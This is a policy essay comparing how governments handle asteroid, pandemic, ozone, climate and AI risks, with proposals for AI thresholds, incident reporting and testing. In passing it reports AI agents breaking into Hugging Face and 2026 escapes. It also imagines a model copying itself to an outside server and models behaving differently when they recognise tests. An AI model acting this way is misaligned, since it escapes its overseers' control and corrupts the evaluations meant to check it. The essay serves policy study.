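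The case for regulating AI cautiously starts from how little anyone knows about its risks. Ziosi calls this an "evidence dilemma", because lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. California chose to collect evidence first. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues for starting with required transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule based on computing power, for instance, could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

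Some senators also fear giving up an advantage to China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," the Republican Joni Ernst said at the September hearing. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly restricts the internet would let rogue AI agents operate freely in its economy. China's rules support Gallego's view on the public use of AI, but they cover less of what Chinese companies may build in private, which matters more for Ernst's point.

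In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organizations will adapt to it slowly, which will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and they call society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents the most neglected defense.

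At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette, an industrial security executive, described an attacker who used AI to try thousands of password combinations on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Defenses this simple don't depend on predicting what the next model can do. But Gaudette added that many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks, and attacks are getting cheaper. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* warns that AI can now produce working attacks in minutes or hours for a fraction of what human experts cost. Good passwords also offer less protection against hundreds of AI agents working together for days.

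The disagreement is mainly about how much time governments have to respond. If AI's effects depend on how fast organizations adopt it, governments can gather evidence and adjust. If the danger can arise inside a company before it releases anything, slow adoption offers little protection. The 2026 escapes show that some harm can begin this way, but they don't show that a catastrophe can.

Uncertainty is a good reason to hesitate before banning a technology or writing detailed technical rules, but a poor reason to give the American testing center $10 million a year and no permanent director. More testers who publish their results would produce evidence that is useful both to people who want to wait for it and to people who want to act now. Uncertainty is also a poor reason for the AI Act to exempt testing, because lawmakers could require companies to secure their tests without deciding how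 likely a catastrophe is.

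## Which explanation fits the cases

Public fear of a danger is a poor guide to how much governments do about it. In 2023 Americans worried more about AI than about asteroids, yet the federal center that tests AI models has less than a tenth of NASA's planetary defense budget. Public perception is one of four possible explanations for such gaps. The others are whether experts agree on an estimate of the risk, who would lose money from prevention, and whether countries leave each other to pay for it.

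The table compares the five cases by the features these explanations rely on and by the four measures of response. The dread entries mostly use YouGov's 2023 poll about human extinction, a rough substitute for ratings on the psychometric scales.

| | Asteroids | Pandemics | Ozone loss | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Low: 37% worried | High: 53% worried | High in the United States, where people feared skin cancer; low in Britain | High: 52% worried | Medium and rising: 46% worried, and liberals worry more now |
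| Familiarity | Low: nobody alive has seen a large impact | High: most adults remember COVID-19 | Low: chemists proposed the danger only in 1974 | Medium: long in the news, but known mostly from statistics | Low: chatbots are familiar, loss of control is not |
| Visibility | Low until a telescope finds one | High in an outbreak, low between them | Low until a 1985 study reported the hole | Low: no single event shows it | Low: incidents happen on company computers |
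| Can experts estimate the probability? | Yes: they can count asteroids and calculate orbits | Roughly: large outbreaks are few | Partly: models forecast the loss before proof came | For warming, yes; for thresholds, no | No: there are no past cases to count |
| Who pays for prevention | Taxpayers, mainly American, because NASA does most of the work | Taxpayers, because few others buy vaccines early | Makers and users of CFCs, who had to switch | Almost everyone, because most production uses energy | Developers, who would test or delay models; taxpayers, who fund public testers |
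| Who profits from the risky activity | Nobody: the hazard is natural | Some farmers and hunters, whose work can spread animal viruses | A few chemical companies, though CFCs earned them little | Fossil fuel companies and users of cheap energy | AI companies, investors and users |
| Spending | Small: about $0.5 billion a year | Medium: $3.7 billion for one American office | Small: substitutes were cheap | Very large: about $2 trillion a year, public and private | Very small: about $90 million a year for the American and British testers |
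| Binding law | Weak: one American search target, which NASA missed | Weak: countries must report outbreaks but face no penalty | Strong: every country ratified the treaty | Weak: countries choose their own targets | Medium: the EU and three states have rules, Congress has none |
| Standing capacity | Medium: permanent offices with few staff | Medium: stockpiles last, trained teams often don't | Strong: a treaty fund and a monitoring network, though the network is shrinking | Strong for research and talks: a scientific panel and yearly meetings | Weak: the offices are new, and the American one keeps losing its leaders |
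| Tested capability | Medium: one deflection worked | Strong: vaccines arrived within a year | Strong: countries phased out almost 99% of the chemicals | Strong for electricity: solar and wind are cheap | Weak: nobody has forced a model off the market |

Several of these ratings are debatable. Five cases are too few to prove any explanation right, but they can show where each one fails.

### Fear and visibility

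Governments directly spend nearly 300 times as much on climate change as on asteroid defense, even though no single event makes climate change visible. If frightening and visible threats got the most action, climate change should get little money.

The perception explanation is easier to defend if it claims that fear affects when governments act more than how much they do. Fear of skin cancer, the 1989 asteroid near miss and Ebola all prompted early steps, but the first asteroid studies brought little money and the White House's health security unit lasted only about three years.

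### An agreed number

The quick official warning about 2024 YR4 is the best evidence that putting numbers on a risk leads to action. The threshold experiments also support this, since most groups cooperated when they knew exactly where the danger began.

However, astronomers had a rough figure for the overall asteroid risk decades before any government acted on it. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of five million near-Earth objects for 150 years and counted three impacts. They estimate that an object over 140 meters hits the Earth about once in 11,000 years. Three impacts is a small sample, and one more or one fewer would change the estimate to once in about 8,000 or 17,000 years. A 1958 estimate of once in about 22,000 years was close for such a rare event, but Congress did not ask for its first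 studies until 32 years later.

Pandemics are similar. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, blame the cycle of panic and neglect partly on a lack of probability estimates, which leads officials to treat outbreaks as unpredictable. But the team published such estimates for pandemic influenza in 2017, and the White House still largely disbanded its health security unit in 2018.

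The ozone case fits worst because countries signed the strongest of these treaties when they had forecasts of the damage but no firm proof of what caused the hole. A number seems to help most when officials have already agreed what to do once it reaches a certain level. An estimate of one impact in 11,000 years doesn't require any action, but the 1 percent rule specifies which organizations must notify whom.

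### Who pays and who profits

Governments may act on a threat when prevention is cheap and harms no industry. This explains well why ozone depletion and climate change drew different responses, a difference Sunstein also traced to costs and benefits. It fits the asteroid search less well, because the search was cheap and harmed no industry but was still underfunded for years after the 2005 law.

The best reply is that the search had no opponents but also few supporters who stood to gain from it, until it became useful for human spaceflight and to a laboratory that needed a mission. Vaccine programs, which companies defend, have likewise lasted better than grants for health workers. This version of the explanation fits more cases, but it is harder to test because someone gains from almost any program.

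With AI, the companies that would pay for prevention also profit from the risky activity. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing the risks and considered users and the public most vulnerable to them. A developer that slows down to work on safety bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules or to offer self-regulation instead. They did not measure lobbying, and base this warning on incentives and on earlier research into how companies influence regulators.

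The events of 2026 give this warning some support. The September accord left AI companies largely to police themselves. But some of their leaders called for a slowdown, and OpenAI asked for more money for the federal testing center. Both requests are compatible with self-interest. A company loses little from better-funded testers who can't block a release, and it may welcome a slowdown that binds its competitors too. The companies' response to the Senate draft, which would let the government block unsafe models, will be stronger evidence.

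### Shared protection and the race with China

Countries may also spend too little on protection that others share. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) finds this pattern in asteroid defense. NASA and ESA seem to provide the vast majority of the world's spending, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Climate change fits too, since each country bears the full cost of its own emissions cuts and gets only part of the benefit.

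The ozone treaty is the hardest case for this explanation, because the United States expected to gain even from acting alone. The United States may be an exception, since few countries used so many CFCs. The treaty also needed trade restrictions to get other countries to join.

Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI. Other countries could use American safety research without paying for it. If the United States restricted its own companies, countries that want AI's economic benefits sooner might respond in ways that increase the risk. American senators who oppose a pause make a similar argument about China.

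The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave races between developers or states a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or 7 percent if governments and organizations took practical, cost-effective measures. They therefore did not think the race makes regulation useless. But the question assumed that governments in general would act, so the estimates don't show what one country could achieve alone.

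The argument from competition also depends on where the danger comes from. If American companies are the most likely to lose control of a system, the United States would protect itself by restraining them, whatever China did. But if a Chinese company would build the same system a few months later, restraining American companies would delay the danger only by those months.

Interests explain the most across the five cases, particularly why the ozone treaty is so much stronger than the climate treaties. They explain pandemics least well, because preparing for a pandemic threatens no large industry, yet governments still let their preparedness teams break up.

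### Spending per expected death

Whether a response is too weak depends on both its budget and the size of the danger. One way to compare the two is to divide yearly spending by expected deaths, meaning the average number of deaths per year over a very long period.

Chevalier's figures for asteroids are about $300 million a year for the United States and, on a generous estimate, $193 million for Europe. Mathias, Wheeler and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Risk Assessment in Support of the 2016 NEO Science Definition Team*, estimated that all potentially hazardous objects cause 2,500 casualties a year, mostly through the global effects of large ones. Objects that astronomers would not yet have found by 2023 accounted for only 180 of these. A 2010 National Research Council report used a figure of 91 deaths a year.

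For pandemics, Madhav and colleagues simulated many possible outbreaks and estimated an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory viruses. They consider this a lower bound, partly because it leaves out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. An older estimate, for influenza alone, was about 720,000. The table uses two American budgets because there is no comparable global figure.

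| | Yearly spending | Expected deaths a year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, objects not yet found | $493 million | 180 | $2.7 million |
| Asteroids, range of estimates | $493 million | 91 to 2,500 | $197,000 to $5.4 million |
| Pandemics, health department's preparedness office, 2026 | $3.7 billion | 720,000 to 2.5 million | $1,500 to $5,100 |
| Pandemics, all American health security, 2019 request | $13.6 billion | 720,000 to 2.5 million | $5,400 to $19,000 |

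Asteroid defense gets between 10 and 3,700 times as much money per expected death as pandemic preparedness. Counting other countries' pandemic budgets would narrow the gap, but the world would have to spend at least $140 billion a year on pandemics to match even the lowest figure for asteroid defense. In 2016 an international commission recommended $4.5 billion a year (Medical Xpress, 2016).

Whether governments should move money from asteroids to pandemics depends on how many deaths the money prevents, so this doesn't prove that they should. NASA expects a 90 percent complete catalog of asteroids over 140 meters to remove 99 percent of the risk from undetected ones. No pandemic program could be expected to remove as large a share of pandemic risk. But even if asteroid spending prevented all 180 deaths, the $13.6 billion spent on pandemics would prevent as many deaths per dollar if it prevented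 about 5,000 a year, or 0.2 percent of the expected total.

The choice of dangers to compare can also be controversial. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* describes how the 2010 report compared asteroids with hazards such as shark attacks and malaria. A draft had also included the World Health Organization's estimate that climate change causes 150,000 deaths a year, but the committee removed it as irrelevant and likely to start a distracting debate. Boslough (2010) objected in *Minority Opinion* that a large impact would kill mainly by changing the climate, and that asteroids and climate change were the only two dangers on the list that could cause a global catastrophe.

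Chevalier concludes that the United States spends too little on asteroids. Chevalier estimates that American efforts cost about $3 billion over ten years and reduce by 1.2 in 100,000 the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the US population in that time. That saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at $0.75 million each, a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark Chevalier takes from the economist Charles Jones.

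But the calculation uses the risk from before anyone had searched for asteroids, and astronomers had found most of the largest ones by 2010. If the same money halved the remaining risk of 180 deaths a year, it would save about 900 lives worldwide in ten years, at $3.3 million each. Only about 38 of those lives would be American, so the cost would be nearly $80 million per American life saved. On those figures, the United States pays mostly to protect people in other countries, which is the opposite of what the collective-action explanation predicts.

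### Why the same calculation fails for AI

The American and British testing bodies together spend about $90 million a year. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years, they spend $11 per expected death. The figure rises to $1,100 if the chance is 0.01 percent, and to $110,000 if it is one in a million. Depending on the probability, AI safety can look more neglected than pandemics or almost as well funded as asteroid defense.

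Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, built a model to find the right amount. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones counts only people alive today. The central case assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that one full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best share of GDP to spend each year, s, then satisfies

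e^(6.93s) = 423 × δ × (1 − s)²

where δ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything. The 6.93 reflects how well spending works. The 423 is 6.93 times 0.5, the share of the risk that spending can remove, times 122, the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The left side rises with s because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. The right side falls because people miss a dollar more when they have less left to consume.

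With no spending, the left side equals 1. Spending is therefore worthwhile only if δ is above 1/423, or 0.24 percent. Jones gives four of the results below, and those for 0.25 and 5 percent come from solving the same equation.

| Chance of extinction | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 32.6% |

Raising the assumed risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, a change that no existing evidence can rule in or out, raises the best amount of spending from zero to almost a sixth of GDP. If spending could remove only a tenth of the danger, the best amount would be zero even at a 1 percent risk. Jones also ran the model with 10 million combinations of assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

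Chevalier, who wrote a response to Jones's paper, doubts that people would pay such sums. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during COVID-19, against a death rate of about 0.3 percent. But people who stayed home mostly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that reduced the risk of extinction from AI would share the benefit with everyone. Jones also treats the loss from extinction as the sum of individual deaths, and it isn't clear that the public does.

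### How far the experts disagree

Saeri and colleagues questioned their experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's answers and reasons and could change their own. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

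On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. These estimates don't belong in Jones's equation, because a $100 billion loss is far from extinction.

The averages also hide sharp disagreements about how likely a catastrophe was, especially one caused by AI that pursues its own goals. The typical expert expected "substantial" harm, which on this scale could mean fewer than 100 deaths. One expert expected AI systems by 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another argued that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects human values.

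Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, partly because they defined a catastrophe as more than 800 million deaths. As a rough illustration, putting those two figures into Jones's equation gives zero and about 4 percent of GDP. The survey's estimates may also be too high because some experts nominated themselves, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to do so.

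### Does uncertainty justify waiting?

If estimates differ this much, governments could reasonably wait for better ones. Otherwise, they might spend heavily on methods that don't work. In Jones's model, the optimal amount to spend is zero when the methods are poor and the risk is low.

Marks (2015), in *Heaven Can't Wait*, argues that people often wait because they misunderstand probability. After the Chelyabinsk explosion, Russia's emergency minister said officials had thought nothing like it would happen for another couple of thousand years, which treats an average interval as a schedule. Marks also objects to treating extinction like an insurable loss, because nobody would be left to compensate. That is true, but if it justified unlimited spending on one threat, it would justify the same for every imaginable way the world could end, and governments could not choose among them.

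In Jones's model, people who must decide before they know the size of a risk should act on its average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the risk of extinction is 0.01 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 10 percent. The average is about 1 percent, and the optimal spending in the model is about 16 percent of GDP, even though this person believes the risk is probably tiny. Uncertainty is therefore not a reason to act as if the lowest estimate were right.

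Waiting makes sense when delay does little harm and people will soon know more. Astronomers who waited a few weeks in 2025 learned that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would miss Earth. With AI, it is unclear what would settle the question in time, and the experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe did not converge over three rounds of exchanging reasons.

Irreversible harm can also be a reason to delay the technology instead of the rules. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that adopting a powerful technology later can be best if its damage would be permanent. But delay also causes permanent losses, because some people die waiting for cures. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI can be worth taking if it also helps people live longer. That is a reason not to hold AI back for long, but a much weaker reason not to spend money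 on safety. Jones's newer model assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, and in 65 percent of its runs the best choice was still to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk.

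## Institutions that could make abstract risks actionable

The warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 reached governments within days because astronomers and officials had agreed years earlier on what to measure, what threshold would trigger a warning, and who had to notify whom. For AI, most of this is still unsettled. Companies, researchers and legislators have proposed institutions to fill the gaps, and many of their ideas come from aviation, climate science and civil defense.

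### A scale for AI

An AI severity scale like the 0-to-10 scale astronomers use for asteroid impacts would need the probability and size of a catastrophe, and experts' estimates of these differ too much to be useful. Most proposals therefore measure how capable a model is, on the assumption that a more capable model could do more damage.

Ordinary AI tests don't stay useful long enough to serve as a scale. The newsletter Understanding AI cites MMLU, a set of exam questions from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent that year, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting their results.

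The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, which comes from exam design. The method estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so researchers can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4. Researchers can add harder tests as old ones become too easy. But the index measures general ability, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

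### What perplexity measures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and it doesn't depend on exam questions.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average, 1.39, is the log-perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and here it is e^1.39, or 4, the same as if the model had guessed evenly among four tokens each time.

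The table uses OpenAI's log-perplexity figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from them if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
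| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI's scores have recently improved much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the old one. The exact rates are uncertain because the figures come from 13 models and a small set of OpenAI's own code.

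### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned this into two principles on November 30. The first is that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could loosen as safety methods and people's abilities improve. The second is that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

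Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what would bind companies now. But OpenAI also published figures that help its competitors and gave critics a specific measure to examine, and Anthropic soon published its own.

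Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, one is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Another is that they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

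Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. Perplexity measures only the earlier stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining also improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit at GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

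*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that, among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could still slow progress, but by half at most. It might slow progress less, since companies would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

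### Why perplexity is easier to game than an orbit

A developer can change a perplexity score without changing how dangerous the model is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could use subtler ones, such as adding training data that worsens the score in a way that is hard to undo.

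Honest companies can also produce scores that can't be compared. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. If one treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the other splits it into two, its average is 0.69 per token, which looks twice as good. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this, and a third party could give every company the same test text.

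Astronomers don't change an asteroid's path by announcing a threshold. Anyone with a good telescope can also check the orbit, whereas outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Astronomers know what an impact would do, but no formula connects perplexity with a particular harm. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on OpenAI's graph, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

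Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit, alongside other measures and with a reasonable third party judging compliance. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods during a pause. If a company then broke the agreement, or a thief stole the methods, AI could improve very quickly. They would therefore also restrict some research on training methods, though compliance with that restriction would be much harder to check than a test score.

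### Thresholds that commit someone to act

Some companies have set thresholds based on particular dangerous abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, a developer usually names in advance an ability that would create intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. To test for it, researchers can ask novices to attempt harmless versions of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the groups' success rates.

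Under such a policy, Anthropic added stronger protection against theft and misuse to its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. Acting before the risk is confirmed is probably the best feature of these policies, because a company that waits for certainty may act too late. But Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. California can now fine large developers that break their published safety plans. This makes the plans harder to ignore, but developers can still weaken them as easily as before.

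Laws based on computing power avoid some of this discretion, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most planned rules assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, while companies were already turning to other methods. Training has also become more efficient. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's law applies only to models above that number, which is ten times Europe's threshold. The California law also counts computing used for later changes to a model, so some of these models may still qualify, though by a shrinking margin.

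Incidents can also prompt a company to pause development without an agreed threshold. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later described a September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". No outside body had to approve the restart. A shared rule would keep a cautious company from losing ground to competitors, which is why OpenAI says it wants one.

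### Learning from near misses

Aviation has a system for learning from mistakes before they kill anyone. On December 1, 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

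The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a program for reporting near misses, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA took over the program in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, publishes the lessons and shares urgent ones quickly. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. The program has received more than two million reports. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It cannot write rules, but the transportation department must answer its recommendations within 90 days.

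AI reporting is newer and covers less. Large developers must report the most serious safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's law will require a report within 72 hours. Under the EU's voluntary code, companies have two to 15 days, depending on the harm (five for a serious cybersecurity breach). Volunteers and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, also collect reports of AI incidents, but largely from the news.

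These rules mainly cover harm that has already happened or clear signs that a catastrophe has become more likely. An AI agent's failed attempt to leave a test environment might not count, though it is the closest equivalent to a pilot's near miss. AI companies also have more reason than pilots to stay silent, because a report can damage their sales, help competitors or invite a lawsuit. A confidential reporting system could ease those concerns, and its staff could warn other companies about a flaw. But complete secrecy would stop the public from learning about an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The aviation system avoids this conflict by excluding accidents, which investigators examine in public.

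### Scientific panels

Governments also need someone other than the AI companies to summarize the evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023, summarizes what is known about AI's abilities, risks and safeguards, but makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. The team publishes shorter updates between editions because a yearly report goes out of date too quickly.

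In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel reports every year and also avoids recommending policies. The United States voted against the list of members when the assembly appointed them in February 2026. The panel can still work, but the vote may limit its influence on the country with the leading AI companies.

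The climate panel shows that a scientific body can last for decades and give negotiators a shared account of the evidence, but also that shared evidence doesn't make countries act. AI panels have a further handicap because much of the evidence about advanced models belongs to companies, whereas climate scientists can measure the air themselves. A panel that can't require companies to share their evidence will learn about new dangers late.

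### Giving a risk an owner

A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it might face. Britain has published one since 2008, based on a secret assessment. The government scores each danger for likelihood and impact and assigns departments to lead the preparation. The register can keep a danger on officials' agendas when it is out of the news.

Britain's experience with COVID-19 shows the limits of this method. The register had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks for years, but the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had relied too much on one influenza scenario and planned more for coping with deaths than for preventing them. The inquiry also recommended against leaving emergencies that affect the whole country to one lead department. Officials could make the same mistake with AI by preparing only for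 the most familiar scenario, such as a cyberattack. The 2023 register described AI mostly as a long-term challenge and did not score it separately.

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defense bill. The act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could badly damage civilization or cause human extinction in the next 30 years. They also had to add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise. RAND, a research organization, published the assessment in October 2024, ten months after the deadline. It covered AI, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and supervolcanoes.

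The act names responsible officials, but it requires them to assess and plan for these risks, not to reduce them. It also requires a new assessment only every ten years. That may be often enough for supervolcanoes, but AI changes faster. GPT-4 was not yet public when the act passed. A useful amendment would require a yearly update on AI and a public response from the agencies that could act on it.

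### Counting catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis

American agencies generally have to compare the costs and benefits of a major rule before adopting it. They can end up leaving an uncertain catastrophe out of this comparison because nobody can estimate its probability. Discounting also reduces the weight given to damage far in the future. A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth $138 billion today at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52 billion at 3 percent and about $1.2 billion at 7 percent. The Biden administration changed the main rate to 2 percent in 2023 and gave agencies more guidance on catastrophic risks. In 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 instructions, which use 3 and 7 percent.

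Agencies can avoid guessing the probability of a disaster by calculating how much a rule would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. The Department of Homeland Security used this method, called break-even analysis, for security rules after the attacks of September 2001. Suppose a rule on AI testing costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would kill a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. The rule would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of the accident by 1 in 10,000.

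This calculation gives officials a more manageable question and makes it harder for them to treat an unknown benefit as zero, but it doesn't show that the rule would achieve that reduction. Someone could also use it to justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so an agency should also have to explain how the rule would prevent the harm. The requirement applies only when an agency proposes a rule, so an agency that ignores a danger doesn't have to calculate the cost of doing nothing.

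### Exercises and protected money

An exercise lets officials discover gaps in a plan before they need it. In April 2024, NASA and FEMA asked officials to respond to a hypothetical asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. The participants lacked both a clear process for deciding on space missions and plans for dealing with the impact. American cybersecurity officials ran two exercises with companies on AI security incidents that year, and used them to write a guide to sharing information.

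Exercises help only if someone has to fix the problems they reveal. In October 2016 Britain practiced for an influenza pandemic and found it could not cope with a severe one. The government had not carried out many of the resulting recommendations when COVID-19 arrived.

Protected funding could help. In 2004 Congress gave Project BioShield $5.6 billion to spend over ten years, so that companies could develop drugs without worrying about each year's budget, though it later moved some of the money to other purposes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A fee raising $100 million a year from AI developers would give the American testing center ten times its present budget, and would be less than 0.02 percent of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. But a regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to restrict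 the companies paying them, so the law should fix the fee and keep it independent of any decision about a model.

### An imagined test result

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it copies itself to an outside server in 6 of 100 trials without being told to. Suppose also that companies and governments have agreed to act if the rate reaches 5 percent. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 12 percent. If the developer ran 1,000 trials and the model copied itself in 60 of them, the range would narrow to about 5 to 8 percent.

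More testing narrows the range of risk estimates, as more observation does for an asteroid. But the estimates are reliable only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. Pachocki expects models to become better at recognizing tests. If they behave differently when they recognize one, 1,000 trials could produce a precise but wrong estimate.

The table follows the result through the steps that would turn it into action.

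| Step | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Company tests; a European duty to evaluate models | A shared test and the 5 percent threshold |
| Confirmation | Outside testers whom the company invites | A clear right to test unreleased models |
| Notification | Summaries of internal risks for California, normally every three months | A duty to report a dangerous result within days |
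| Response | Official contacts in California and the EU | An official who must answer by a deadline |
| Action | The company's own policy; European powers over models on the market | A clear power to stop training or internal use |
| All-clear | The company's own judgment | An outside body that decides when safeguards are adequate |

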